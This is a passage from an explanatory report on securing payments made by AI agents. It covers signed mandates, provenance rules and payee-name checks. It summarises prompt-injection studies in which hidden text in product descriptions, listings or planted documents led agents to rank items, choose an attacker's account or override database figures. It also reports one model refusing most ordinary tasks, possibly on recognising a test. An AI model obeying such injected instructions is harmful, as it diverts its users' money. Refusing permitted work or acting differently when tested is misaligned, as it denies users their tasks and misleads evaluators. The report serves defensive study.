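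The shop can therefore verify that the manager approved either this basket or limits that cover it. The card network can verify that the payment belongs to the basket. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard for online shopping, the buyer-side signature also covers the shop's signature, according to the protocol's *AP2 Mandates*. This makes it hard for either side to swap in a different basket later.

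None of these checks can prove that the seals fit the pump or that the price is right. If the shop enters a wrong price, it signs that price, and the later checks confirm only that nobody has altered it. The specification's limit on reuse is also weak. An agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, but the rule depends on the agent following it, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker.

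The first version of AP2 supports cards, and real-time bank transfers are planned. So for now, the protocol suits the purchase of the seals better than the 100,000-euro transfer to Poland.

### Valid signatures on bad choices

An agent chooses a product before the purchase is signed. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether an attacker could influence that choice. They built a shopping system with four agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. The system followed the older version of AP2, in which the user was present and approved each mandate.

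In ten runs without an attack, the system ranked products sensibly. In another ten, the researchers hid an instruction in one product's description, such as an order to always rank it first. The system put that product first every time, and in six of these runs the ranking clearly contradicted the user's preferences. In a third set of ten runs, an attacker posing as an ordinary user asked for other customers' data and obtained some of it twice. Those leaks were a failure of access control and have little to do with mandates.

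The experiment was small, and the model is now old. Debi and colleagues also measured rankings rather than purchases, and a user who reviewed the basket could still have rejected the shoes. But with open mandates, nobody reviews the basket, so the purchase would go through if it stayed within the limits. A false product description could have the same effect without any hidden instruction.

An agent can also pay the wrong party without its language model making any mistake. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, July 2026), a study from Ariel University in Israel, reports 33 flaws in three systems that agents use to trade. One, CoralOS, lets agents hire other agents on remote servers. Before paying, it requests a wallet address from the remote server and uses whatever address it receives. Louck ran CoralOS's own code against a rogue server, and the code accepted the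 attacker's address as the recipient. The demonstration did not include a transfer because the service that provides test currency limited requests.

A better language model would not prevent this, because the model plays no part in choosing the address. The model does matter when the false address appears in a marketplace listing. Louck wrote a payment service listing with an instruction to send money to the attacker's address, supposedly for compliance reasons, and tested eight models 180 times each. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose that address every time, and GPT-4o chose it in 68% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two others never did.

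Fourteen of the 33 flaws concern AP2, though Louck found nearly all of these by reading its sample code and demonstrated only one on a running system. Google's bug bounty programme declined the AP2 reports. Two of the findings bear directly on payments: the specification does not enforce restrictions on who receives the money, and a timing flaw in the sample code could let two simultaneous requests spend the same payment token.

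By default, none of the three systems limits payments to a list of permitted destinations. Such a list would have blocked the attacker's address in CoralOS, whatever the remote server returned.

### Rules about where a value came from

The simplest source rule checks only the payee. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026), a gateway between the agent and its tools accepts a recipient only if the user named it or the organisation's directory lists it. A provenance rule checks how the agent obtained the account number. This requires software that labels each value with its origin and keeps the label attached as the agent works.

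CaMeL, the 2025 defence that plans an agent's tool calls from the user's request alone, combines such labels with two language models. One writes the plan as a short program, and the other reads invoices and other untrusted material but can't use tools. *CaMeLoT (2026)*, which extends CaMeL, explains that ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the values and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

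The manufacturer could write its policy as follows. Let *S(a)* be the set of sources that supplied the account number *a* or influenced which number the program picked. The payment tool accepts the number only if

*S(a)* ⊆ {user, purchase orders, vendor master file}.

Now suppose a finance clerk asks the agent to pay the invoice for a particular purchase order. The agent's program could get the account number in three ways:

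- **It copies the number from the invoice.** Then *S(a)* = {invoice}, and the tool refuses to pay, even if the number is genuine.
- **It looks up the supplier named on the invoice.** The number comes from the vendor master file, but the invoice determined which record the program opened, so *S(a)* = {invoice, vendor master file}. The tool refuses again. This may seem too strict, but otherwise a forged invoice could direct the payment to a different supplier in the file.
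- **It looks up the supplier named on the purchase order.** Then *S(a)* = {user, purchase orders, vendor master file}, and the tool accepts the number.

The policy therefore requires the agent to start from the company's orders, not from whatever arrives in its inbox. The amount needs a separate rule because the invoice is a legitimate source for it. The tool could accept an invoice's amount once the three-way match has confirmed it.

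*Trident (2026)* describes a similar rule for a caterer's invoice, in which only the account on the caterer's vendor record can fill the recipient field. It also treats anything an agent wrote during an earlier task as untrusted. Otherwise, an agent could copy a forged account number into the vendor master file during one task and read it back in a later task with a trusted label.

### What these rules cost

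*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on simulated banking, travel and office tasks that several agents shared. For each model, the study ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 cases with a hidden instruction.

| Language model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0.0% | 91.1% → 84.4% |
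| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 86.6% → 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% | 78.4% → 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% → 0.0% | 27.8% → 13.4% |

Claude Fable 5 refused more than half of the ordinary tasks, perhaps because it recognised the test, so its completion rates cover only the 45 tasks it did not refuse. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by 13 percentage points without any gain in this test, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might have got through.

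Most of the lost tasks failed because CaMeL finalizes the program before it sees any data. If an invoice mentions a credit note, the agent can't fetch it unless the program already allows for that step. The few successful attacks exploited messages between agents. One agent put text from a web page into its message to another, which treated the whole message as its user's request. This is a risk for companies that divide invoice work among several agents, as C3 AI does. A modified version that passed such text separately stopped every attack, but with it GPT-5.5 completed only 66.0% of the tasks.

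These tests used no policies about where values came from, so they measured protection against hidden commands but not against a forged account number. A payee rule can also block legitimate payments. In a small banking test, *aiAuthZ (2026)* found that a strict list of known payees reduced the completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a first payment to a new payee. This matters less in accounts payable, where a new supplier should be set up before anyone pays it.

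Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (*Agent-Sentry*, 2026) tried to let agents complete more tasks by learning what normal behaviour looks like. Their system records the source of each value an agent passes to a tool and compares the pattern with earlier legitimate runs. If the pattern is ambiguous, the system checks whether sensitive values are already known and came from trusted sources. A language model judges any remaining cases.

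On two public sets of tasks, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of ordinary tasks. Agent-Sentry blocked 91% to 93% of attacks and allowed 69% to 87% of ordinary runs, depending on the version. The paper's headline figure of 95.1% comes from a version fitted to the same runs it was tested on. The comparison also favours Agent-Sentry, because the researchers replayed recorded runs through it, whereas CaMeL had to do the tasks itself.

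CaMeL's 31.0% is well below the rates that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured with stronger models, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security (2025)* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of unprotected agents. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference, because Sequeira and colleagues included open-ended tasks from a benchmark whose developers reported that CaMeL completed none of them.

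Agent-Sentry's flexibility makes it weaker against forged invoices. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number is new, the language model checks the text around the number. It should block a number that follows a phrase like "use this account instead". But Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that it won't reliably stop a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number. The manufacturer's stricter policy would stop that payment, but it would also stop payments to genuine new accounts that nobody has yet entered in the file.

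### When the approved source is wrong

Suppose that the day before the payment run, an employee replaces the Polish supplier's account number in the vendor master file with an accomplice's. The agent starts from the purchase order and looks up the account number, and the payment tool accepts it because every source is permitted. If the finance manager has signed a mandate for this supplier's invoices up to 100,000 euros, that signature is valid too. The manufacturer then sends 100,000 euros to the accomplice.

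Both checks have worked as designed. A signature check depends on who held the key and whether anyone has changed the document. A source rule depends on the path a value took to the payment tool. The employee's edit affects none of these, but the account number is no longer the supplier's. Both checks give the same result for a correct number and a false one, so passing them can't establish that the number is correct.

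CaMeL also cannot detect faulty tools because, as Qu and colleagues point out, it assumes that tools work as described. If a faulty lookup tool returned another supplier's account number, the number would still carry the label "vendor master file".

The Polish supplier could sign its own bank details, and the payment tool could refuse any account number without the supplier's valid signature. That would block the employee's edit, but the manufacturer would first have to find out which key belongs to the supplier. A fraudster who poses as the supplier during set-up can provide a key as easily as an account number, and one who later steals the real key can sign a new number. Louck acknowledges the same limit in a proposed defence that requires marketplaces to sign their listings, since a signature made with a stolen key still verifies. At some point, the manufacturer needs evidence from outside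 the chain of signatures to confirm that only the supplier controls the key.

### Fewer places to guard, and better evidence

Supporters of signatures and source rules can accept this limit and still argue that these methods make the remaining problem much smaller. Once a source rule excludes invoices, emails, web pages and saved notes, the company can concentrate its checks on the vendor master file and the software that reads it.

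Suppose the manufacturer receives 2,000 invoices each month, and ten suppliers change their bank details. If it takes 15 minutes to verify an account number properly, checking every invoice would take 500 hours a month. Checking only the changes would take two and a half hours, which is short enough for the company to verify each one thoroughly.

Signatures and labels also help establish afterwards what happened. In a dispute over an AP2 purchase, an investigator can recompute the hash of the checkout document to confirm that the mandates and receipts belong together. Once matched, these records show what the user approved and what the shop and payment processor accepted. AP2 does not specify how long to keep them or how to settle the dispute. For the Polish invoice, a provenance log would show that the agent took the account number from the vendor master file, so investigators could go straight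 to that file's edit history.

This evidence does not always help the buyer. If a hidden instruction in a product description leads an agent to choose the wrong shoes and the user signs for them, the shop can produce a valid mandate for those shoes. The mandate doesn't record why the agent chose them.

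## What makes a check independent

A check is independent when whoever or whatever corrupted the original value would have to defeat the check separately. The 15 minutes the manufacturer spends verifying a changed account number are wasted if the fraudster who supplied the number can also supply the answer to the check.

Whether a check is independent depends on what has been corrupted. Phoning the supplier on the number in the vendor master file is a good way to detect a forged email, but a poor way to detect fraud by an employee who can edit both the bank details and the phone number. The fraudster in the Baltimore case submitted a false contact for the supplier before asking for a change of account. If the city had then asked the contact on file to confirm the new account, it would probably have reached the fraudster.

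### Source, channel and judge

A check's source is the record or party that its evidence comes from. Its channel is the route the evidence takes, such as a mailbox, a phone line or a software tool. Its judge is the person or program that compares the evidence with the original value. Many checks look separate because one of these differs, even though another is corrupted.

| Check | What it can catch | What it lets through |
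|---|---|---|
| Calling the same exchange-rate tool twice | A one-off glitch | A feed that stays wrong |
| Asking a second model to read the same invoice | Some misread digits | A forged invoice |
| Ringing the number printed on the invoice | The agent's misreading, or a real supplier's typing error | A forged invoice with the fraudster's phone number |
| Comparing two rate feeds that resell one upstream feed | A fault at one reseller | An error in the upstream feed |
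| Asking the supplier portal to confirm a number that someone typed into it | A copying error between the portal and the file | A false number entered with a stolen login |

The phone call is the most misleading of these checks. It uses a new channel and a human voice, but the phone number came from the invoice, so anyone who forges the invoice chooses who answers. The two rate feeds have different names, contracts and software but share a source, which the manufacturer can discover only by asking each provider where it gets its rates. The portal's answer shows that the number has not changed since someone entered it, but not who entered it.

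ToxicBench, Tao and Yin's benchmark of altered tool results, similarly separates three kinds of evidence: evidence that is not a copy of the first result, evidence from a fresh action, and evidence from a different upstream source. Agents could recompute a total from the original rows, but all 133 tasks in the initial set reused the same source tables, so no check would have caught an error in those tables.

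### The arithmetic

Suppose a source is wrong 1% of the time, and a separate check misses 1% of those errors. Then 0.01% of payments are wrong and still pass. At 2,000 invoices a month, the source produces 20 wrong values, and about one gets past the check every five months. If the check draws on the same record as the original value, it misses all 20 errors every month.

Most real checks fall between these extremes. Let *p* be the share of values that are wrong, *s* the share of those errors that also corrupt the check, and *m* the share of the remaining errors that the check misses. The share of payments that are wrong and pass is

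*p* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*].

If *p* and *m* are both 1%, an overlap of only 5% raises the result from 0.01% to about 0.06%. Making the check perfect in all other cases would lower the result only to 0.05%, but halving the overlap would lower it to 0.035%. Once a check is reasonably accurate, the company gains more by removing what the check shares with the original value than by making the check more accurate.

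### Why frequencies are not enough against an adversary

These percentages apply to accidental errors. A fraudster deliberately targets the 5% of cases in which the value and the check depend on something in common. For example, if the manufacturer confirms new bank details by replying to the supplier's email, an intruder in the supplier's mailbox controls both the request and the confirmation. The check then fails nearly every time, even if it rarely misses a typing error.

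Even a check with no such overlap gives less protection than one would expect from its miss rate if the fraudster can keep trying. If a forged request has a 1% chance of passing at any one company, and the fraudster sends it to 100 companies whose checks fail independently, it has a 63% chance of passing at least once.

An attacker can also corrupt something that the check doesn't examine. In one version of their investment experiment, Wu and colleagues left every number correct and changed only the news headlines. The agents' recommendations still shifted significantly, and none of the monitors, which checked for inconsistent numbers, detected anything.

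A useful way to judge whether checks against fraud are independent is to count the separate things an attacker must control to pass them all. An attacker who controls one mailbox may be able to supply a false invoice, a letter on headed paper and an email confirmation, so a second email confirmation from that mailbox adds no protection. If the buyer also calls a phone number that the manufacturer has used for years, the attacker must control the phone line as well.

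### Asking a second model

A second language model that reads the same invoice adds no new evidence. If the invoice is forged, even a perfect reading will confirm the forged number. The second model can at best catch the first one's mistakes, and it catches fewer than multiplying their error rates would suggest, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the joint rate is

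*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time when their errors are unrelated, and 5% of the time when the weaker model makes every error the stronger one makes. In tests of 15 open-weight models, the average correlation between errors in written answers was 0.25. At that correlation, the formula gives 2.1%, about four times the rate for unrelated errors.

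Choosing a second model from another developer may not stop both models from accepting the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with two methods of reading a model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the two models under both methods, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under the other. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than their family. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models also tend to have more strongly correlated errors.

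Larger panels don't help much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel provided about as much independent information as 2.2 separate judges (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were unrelated. Some of the 51 may be matters of opinion, since people also disagree about many of these sentences, but mathematics problems show a similar pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17, more than twice as many as expected from the correlations between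 pairs of models.

Neither experiment gave the judges false evidence. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni (2026) calculated how false evidence affects a majority vote. If nine voters are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. If bad evidence reaches all nine in 10% of cases and raises each voter's error rate to 80% in those cases, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases overall.

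When voters share the same bad evidence, their agreement can be a poor guide to which decisions need review. If that evidence misleads each voter 90% of the time, unanimous decisions are wrong in 24% of cases, about twice the rate for all decisions. Using the available checks on close votes does worse than choosing cases at random. A verifier that relies on the same bad evidence can even add errors. If the evidence misleads each voter 80% of the time, a verifier that is almost always right in ordinary cases but always wrong when the evidence is bad raises the overall error rate from 11.57% to 11.80%, even when it checks every case.

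A forged account number is a more extreme case than any in this model. Nine accurate readers of the invoice would all report the same false number, so their agreement would show only that the number was legible.

### Checking again

ToxicBench shows why tests of rechecking need careful reading. Tao and Yin gave an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 118 tasks with altered tool results and compared four procedures:

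| Procedure | Share of tasks correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.89 | 17 seconds |
| Second attempt, told to verify the first answer | 0.90 | 34 seconds |
| The same, with a checklist of units, labels and sources for both attempts | 0.97 | 40 seconds |
| Second attempt from scratch, without seeing the first answer | 1.00 | 36 seconds |

The plain second attempt did best, perhaps partly because seeing a first answer can anchor the reviewer. But its lead over the explicit instruction to verify is less certain than it looks. On a separate set of 20 tasks, human graders marked both procedures correct on all 20, while the automatic scorer had marked the explicit instruction correct on only 16. The graders and the scorer both marked the single attempt correct on 16.

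The perfect score for retrying depends on the software altering only the first suitable result in each run, so that a second attempt could obtain the correct one. A network glitch can behave this way, but a false number in the vendor master file will still be there when the agent looks again. *When Tools Lie* also used one-time corruption. Its agents solved every mathematics problem when the software made them reconsider their answers, but in 11 of the 55 corrupted runs they had repeated the same calculation and received the true result.

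Tao and Yin's test on public datasets included agents that started again and agents that reviewed their earlier work. Reviewing did no better than retrying. When the tool now returned clean data, all 48 retries and 47 of 48 reviews were correct, and the one failed review ran out of steps. When the tool kept returning the false value, every retry and every review failed.

The agents could have avoided this by computing a doubtful average from the total and the count, or by reading the original rows, because the tool falsified only the requested figure. No agent successfully made such a query in the runs where the false evidence persisted. On their first attempt, agents answered 20 of 24 questions correctly when the tool changed one of three copies of the figure, and none when it changed all three. A forger may therefore fail to deceive an agent by changing the account number on an invoice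 but not in the attached letter, and succeed by changing both.

Repeated corruption in the main benchmark gave similar results. Across 1,572 runs, in which the software altered each suitable result with a probability of 25% to 100%, there were 101 cases in which an agent checked a false answer and still adopted it. In 78 of these cases, every relevant check also returned altered data. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, but only one of those checks contained the correct answer in a form that the software could identify. Most of these agents had therefore looked for confirmation in data that was also wrong, rather than overlooking a correct value. At 100%, the scorer found no agent that had adopted a false answer without checking, so a company that measured only how often its agent checks would have found no failures.

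### Choosing between sources that disagree

A separate source helps only if the agent responds sensibly when the two sources disagree. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six systems that answer questions from company databases. In one type of attack, a planted document contradicted the database, for example by stating that all revenue figures should be multiplied by 1.5. In another, a forged policy document looked newer or more complete than the real one. An attack counted as successful if the system's answer came within 10% of the attacker's target.

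| System | Document contradicts database | Forged policy document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAnalyze | 100% | 68% |
| BigQuery (commercial) | 84% | 88% |
| Databricks (commercial) | 80% | 80% |
| DB-GPT | 52% | 36% |
| LAMBDA | 16% | 44% |
| DataInterpreter | 0% | 8% |

DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database, so its low rates don't show good judgment. Databricks blocked nearly every attempt to make it take an unauthorised action, but it accepted most of the planted documents. Each system faced only 25 attacks of each type, so small differences mean little.

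The systems had no rule for which source should take priority, so the outcome depended on the language model's tendencies. When Wang and colleagues replaced DB-GPT's model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with three others, the success rate of the first attack fell from 52% to between 8% and 12%. Forged policies still succeeded in 28% to 44% of cases, and they succeeded more often with Claude Sonnet 4.6 than with DeepSeek-V3.2. Wang and colleagues recommend recording the origin and authority of each piece of evidence and making the order of priority explicit.

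Without such an order, a fraudster can get a false claim accepted by repeating it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 older open-weight models conflicting facts about fictional people and places. The models generally preferred government sources to social media users, but showing the same social media user's claim twice reversed the preference. When two users backed the claim in a single table, so that the text appeared only once, the models mostly still preferred the government source. They were responding to repeated text more than to the number of supporters. An instruction to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Most models seldom chose the option of answering that the question could not be settled.

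In the Polish invoice example, the fraudster's account number might appear in the payment details, an attached letter and the email signature, while the true number appears only once, in the vendor master file. An agent that counts mentions would favor the fraudster's number. It should instead count those three mentions as one source, because they all come from the same email.

Agents also leave contradictions unresolved. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample is biased because it excludes runs that succeeded after an agent corrected an error. Even so, a payment should not depend on an agent acting on a mismatch when ordinary software can block the transfer.

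### When to stop, and what it costs

When two sources disagree about a payment, the agent should first apply any rule that the company set in advance. If the contract names the central bank's rate, the agent should use that rate and treat the commercial feed's figure only as a reason to look for a fault. Without a rule, the agent should hold the payment and look for evidence that comes from a different source and through a different channel than either disputed value. It should not average the values, take a vote or choose the more plausible one. If the new evidence doesn't settle the question, or the agent finds none, it should give a person both values and a record of where each came from.

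Holding payments has drawbacks even when nothing is wrong. In *When Tools Lie*, compulsory review led each of the two models to flag one of 31 correct results, or 3.2%. At that rate, the manufacturer would hold 64 correct invoices a month, and its staff would spend 16 hours clearing them at 15 minutes each. Tao and Yin also tested agents that gave no answer when two attempts disagreed. On 20 numerical tasks with correct data, these agents got 13 right, compared with 19 for agents that rechecked about half the tasks. The sample is tiny, and other failures may explain part of the gap.

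Whether to hold a payment therefore depends on the amount at stake. If a hold costs 20 euros in staff time, it is worth it when the chance of an error multiplied by the possible loss exceeds 20 euros. For an account number on a 100,000-euro invoice, the chance of an error only has to exceed 0.02%. If two exchange rates for the same invoice differ by 0.1%, only about 100 euros is at stake, so the chance would have to exceed 20%. Late fees and lost discounts raise these thresholds.

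A fraudster can also exploit a policy of stopping, since a forged invoice in the Polish supplier's name could delay payment of the real one. The manufacturer can limit the damage by holding only the disputed invoice and setting a deadline for resolving it.

When an invoice and the vendor master file list different account numbers, a fixed rule about which to trust can't settle which is correct, because suppliers change banks and files go out of date. The manufacturer needs evidence from a source that neither the invoice's sender nor its own staff control, such as the bank that holds the account.

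## Checking who owns a bank account

In much of Europe, the manufacturer's bank can now ask the Polish supplier's bank whose name is on the account before sending a payment. The answer won't show whether the people who opened the account work for the supplier, or whether the supplier wants this invoice paid there. The manufacturer has to contact the supplier directly to find that out.

### How a payee-name check works

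Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), banks in the euro area have had to offer a payee-name check on euro transfers since 9 October 2025, free of charge. The official name is Verification of Payee, and it has four steps:

1. The manufacturer's software gives its bank the account number and the payee's name.
2. The manufacturer's bank sends both to the bank that holds the account.
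3. That bank compares the name with its own records and replies.
4. The manufacturer's bank passes on the result before the manufacturer can authorise the transfer.

The European Payments Council's *Clarifications about the provision of VOP-services for bulk files* lists the four possible answers. The council, a banking industry body, wrote the scheme's rulebook. It leaves the decision to the payer, so the last column here is a suggested rule for an agent.

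| Answer | Meaning | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name and account number correspond | Pay, provided the number is unchanged or the supplier has confirmed it |
| Close match | The names differ slightly, and the payer learns the recorded name | Hold the payment and compare the recorded name with the contract and the company register |
| No match | The account is under another name | Stop, and have someone call the supplier on a number already on file |
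| Verification not possible | The bank could not complete the check | Hold a first payment to this account and use another method |

The regulation requires banks to let payers authorise a transfer even after a "no match" warning, so an agent that ignores the warning can still send the money. Agents sometimes notice a false value and use it anyway, so the manufacturer should program its payment software to refuse any transfer that gets a "no match".

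*Verification of Payee*, documentation from the payment company Fire, shows a transfer to "John Doe" for which the software returned a partial match and the name "John Dome". An agent with permission to edit supplier records might change the name to "John Dome", repeat the check and get a match. This would replace a warning with a confirmation, even though the agent had learned nothing new about who owns the account. With company names, one extra word can mean a different company.

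The check also depends on where the agent gets the name it sends. Suppose a forged invoice asks for payment to "our collection partner, Baltic Trade UAB", and the fraudster has an account in that name. If the agent copies the name from the invoice, the bank will correctly report a match. The agent has to take the name from the contract or the company register instead.

Banks also differ in how strictly they compare names. According to Numeral, a payment software company, the rulebook prescribes no matching method, so the bank that receives the request decides what counts as a close match. One reason to be strict is that every close match reveals a customer's name, so someone could use lax matching to collect names. An agent that keeps trying spellings until one matches would be doing much the same thing.

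### Trading names and foreign accounts

Suppose the Polish supplier prints a trading name on its invoices, but its bank has only its legal name on record. The regulation accepts either name, but the bank can compare only against the one it has, so a genuine account may come back as "no match".

A tax number or a Legal Entity Identifier, an international reference code for companies, avoids this problem. The payee's bank must check such an identifier if it has it on file and the payer's bank offers a way to submit it. This also helps against namesakes, because a fraudster who registers a company under the supplier's name in another country will get a different tax number. Where neither bank supports identifiers, the manufacturer can confirm the legal name with the supplier once and store it beside the trading name.

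Some suppliers collect money through a payment company that holds one account for many clients. In that case, the payer can provide extra details, and the payment company must confirm whether the supplier is one of its clients.

A gap in the scheme affects the pump-housing purchase. Poland doesn't use the euro, so its banks have until 9 July 2027 to comply, though they may start earlier. Until then, a check on the supplier's real account may return "verification not possible". If a fraudster substitutes an account in Lithuania, which uses the euro, the check should return "no match". A fraudster who knows the rules will therefore choose an account in Poland or outside Europe.

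The manufacturer would get no answer for a supplier in Vietnam, for example, because the European Payments Council tells banks not to send requests to banks outside the scheme. Convera's *Verification of Payee (VoP)*, another payment company's guide, distinguishes this case from a request that failed for technical reasons. The agent should retry a failed request, but retrying won't help with an account outside the scheme. The agent also shouldn't treat a missing answer as harmless, because fraudsters could then get past the check by using an account in a country outside the scheme.

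### Payment runs and the opt-out

For a payment run, the manufacturer sends its bank a single file with many transfers. The regulation lets business customers opt out of the name check for such files and opt back in at any time. Opting out saves work because a company that keeps the check must adapt its software to handle close matches and failures across a whole file. Banks may run the check before the company submits the file or flag exceptions afterwards. The European Payments Council looked for a standard method in 2024, found none that most national banking communities would accept, and paused the work. A company with several banks may therefore need a different set-up for each.

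The council says that if a company opts out, account numbers it has used successfully "can still be trusted". This is reasonable for numbers that haven't changed, but the opt-out covers the whole file, including a number that an employee swapped the evening before. A payment that goes through also doesn't prove that the number is the supplier's, since Baltimore's payments reached the fraudster's account without technical trouble. A number should count as proven only once the supplier has acknowledged receiving money there.

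The manufacturer can opt out for the run and still get most of the protection. It checks each new or changed account number individually, then saves it to a list that the people who maintain the vendor master file can't edit. Just before the run, ordinary software compares the file with the list and removes any payment whose number differs.

### Measured effects in Britain

Britain's version is called Confirmation of Payee. The payer's bank asks the payee's bank directly and gets one of the same four answers within five seconds, according to *6 ways to future-proof for FedNow's latest update* by RedCompass Labs, a payments consultancy. The consultancy says this check and the warnings banks show during a payment have pushed redirection fraud to a record low.

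UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives the losses from scams in which victims authorised the payment themselves:

| Type of scam | Losses in 2020 (£m) | Losses in 2025 (£m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected invoices and similar payments | 68.8 | 41.3 | −40% |
| The same, businesses and other organisations only | 43.6 | 28.0 | −36% |
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | 90.9 | 55.5 | −39% |
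| Goods or services that never arrive | 51.1 | 118.1 | +131% |
| All authorised scams | 420.7 | 576.4 | +37% |

The pattern fits what a name check can do, since the check can expose an account that doesn't belong to the intended supplier but does little for a buyer whose intended seller is dishonest. However, police and bank impersonation fell by almost as much, and UK Finance attributes that fall mainly to public campaigns and warnings during payment. The figures don't separate the effect of the name check from that of the warnings.

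Businesses also benefited less than individuals. Cases of redirected payments fell by 63% for individuals and by 33% for businesses and other organisations. The average loss for businesses and other organisations stayed at roughly £23,000 to £24,000. UK Finance points out that businesses regularly make large genuine payments, which makes a fraudulent one harder to spot.

Fraud may also be moving to accounts that the check doesn't cover. Losses on international payments rose from £22.7 million in 2020 to £69.6 million in 2025, but these figures include all authorised scams, so redirected invoices may account for little of the money lost.

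### What American companies can use

The United States has no equivalent duty to check names. The Federal Reserve introduced a tool for banks in January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Europe's Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026). The tool checks a name and account number before a payment, initially against 12 months of past transactions, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Payee Name Verification*. RedCompass Labs notes two weaknesses of this design: a new account has no history to search, and no bank is responsible for the accuracy of the data.

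Changed bank details often involve an account that the payer has never used, though other payers may have. If a tool for checking account ownership relies on names that earlier payers entered, one successful diversion could make a false account look familiar. Such a tool might still have helped in Baltimore, where the receiving bank noticed the wrong name only after the money had arrived.

Nacha, which writes the rules for the American bank-transfer network ACH, takes a broader approach. Its new fraud-monitoring rules took effect on 20 March 2026 for banks that send payments and the largest business users, and on 19 June for all other businesses. According to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, a company that pays suppliers over the network must have procedures reasonably intended to identify payments made under "false pretenses". These include payments obtained by lying about who owns an account,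 but not payments for fake or poor-quality goods.

The rules don't require any particular check, so a company could comply without ever using a name check. Companies also don't have to monitor payments before sending them. Nacha suggests controls on changes to suppliers' payment details and requires companies to review their procedures at least once a year.

Nacha (2026) emphasises that banks receiving payments must now monitor for fraud too. They can see things the payer can't, such as a large payment arriving in a newly opened account. A receiving bank that finds a payment suspicious may delay access to the money or return it.

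### Calling the supplier back

A callback uses the supplier's own knowledge of where it banks. Done properly, it goes like this:

1. The payment software holds the change of account and any payment that depends on it.
2. A clerk takes the supplier's phone number from a record older than the request, such as the signed contract.
3. The clerk places a new call to that number. Returning a missed call or using a number from the request doesn't count.
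4. The clerk asks the supplier's finance department to read out the new account number. Reading it to them invites a careless "yes".
5. The clerk records who confirmed the number, when, and on which line.

A successful callback shows that someone at the supplier's established phone number vouches for the account. The check fails if the fraudster has already changed the number on file, has taken over the phone line or has an accomplice at the supplier. It can also fail if the person who answers is honest but relies on a forged email from their boss to confirm the account.

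Some companies that sell verification software think manual callbacks no longer work. *AI and Vendor Fraud*, an interview published by one such company, Trustpair, asserts that cloned voices and identities have made them "obsolete". Its main example is the engineering firm Arup, which lost $25 million after fraudsters imitated its chief financial officer on a video call.

In that case, the employee trusted faces and voices on a call that the fraudsters had staged, and nobody called the real executive back on a known number. The case is good evidence that recognising a colleague's voice no longer proves who is speaking. But a callback relies on the phone number and doesn't depend on the clerk recognising the voice of the supplier's bookkeeper, whom the clerk may never have heard before. To defeat a callback, a fraudster has to answer the supplier's phone, and cloning a voice doesn't make that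 possible.

Incoming calls were weak evidence even before voice cloning, as the fake chief financial officer's call to Baltimore showed. Cloning makes them more dangerous because they can now also fool a clerk who knows the executive. Callbacks are at risk too if the clerk dials the number in a forged request, because the clerk may reach what sounds like a well-staffed office, created with the voice software that the Journal of Accountancy describes.

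Trustpair also cites a figure that 71% of businesses report more AI-driven fraud, but this doesn't measure how often callbacks fail. Its complaint that callbacks are slow has more merit. The manufacturer can easily make the calls for ten changes a month, but a company with thousands of changes may need software to sort them first.

Banks still recommend callbacks. In *Helping you protect your payments as AI changes the fraud landscape*, Khilnani tells business customers of the American bank Wells Fargo not to reply to an emailed change request, but to call their known contact on the number in their own system. The article also describes the $25 million deepfake video call, so the advice was written with deepfakes in mind.

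### Test payments, letters, databases and portals

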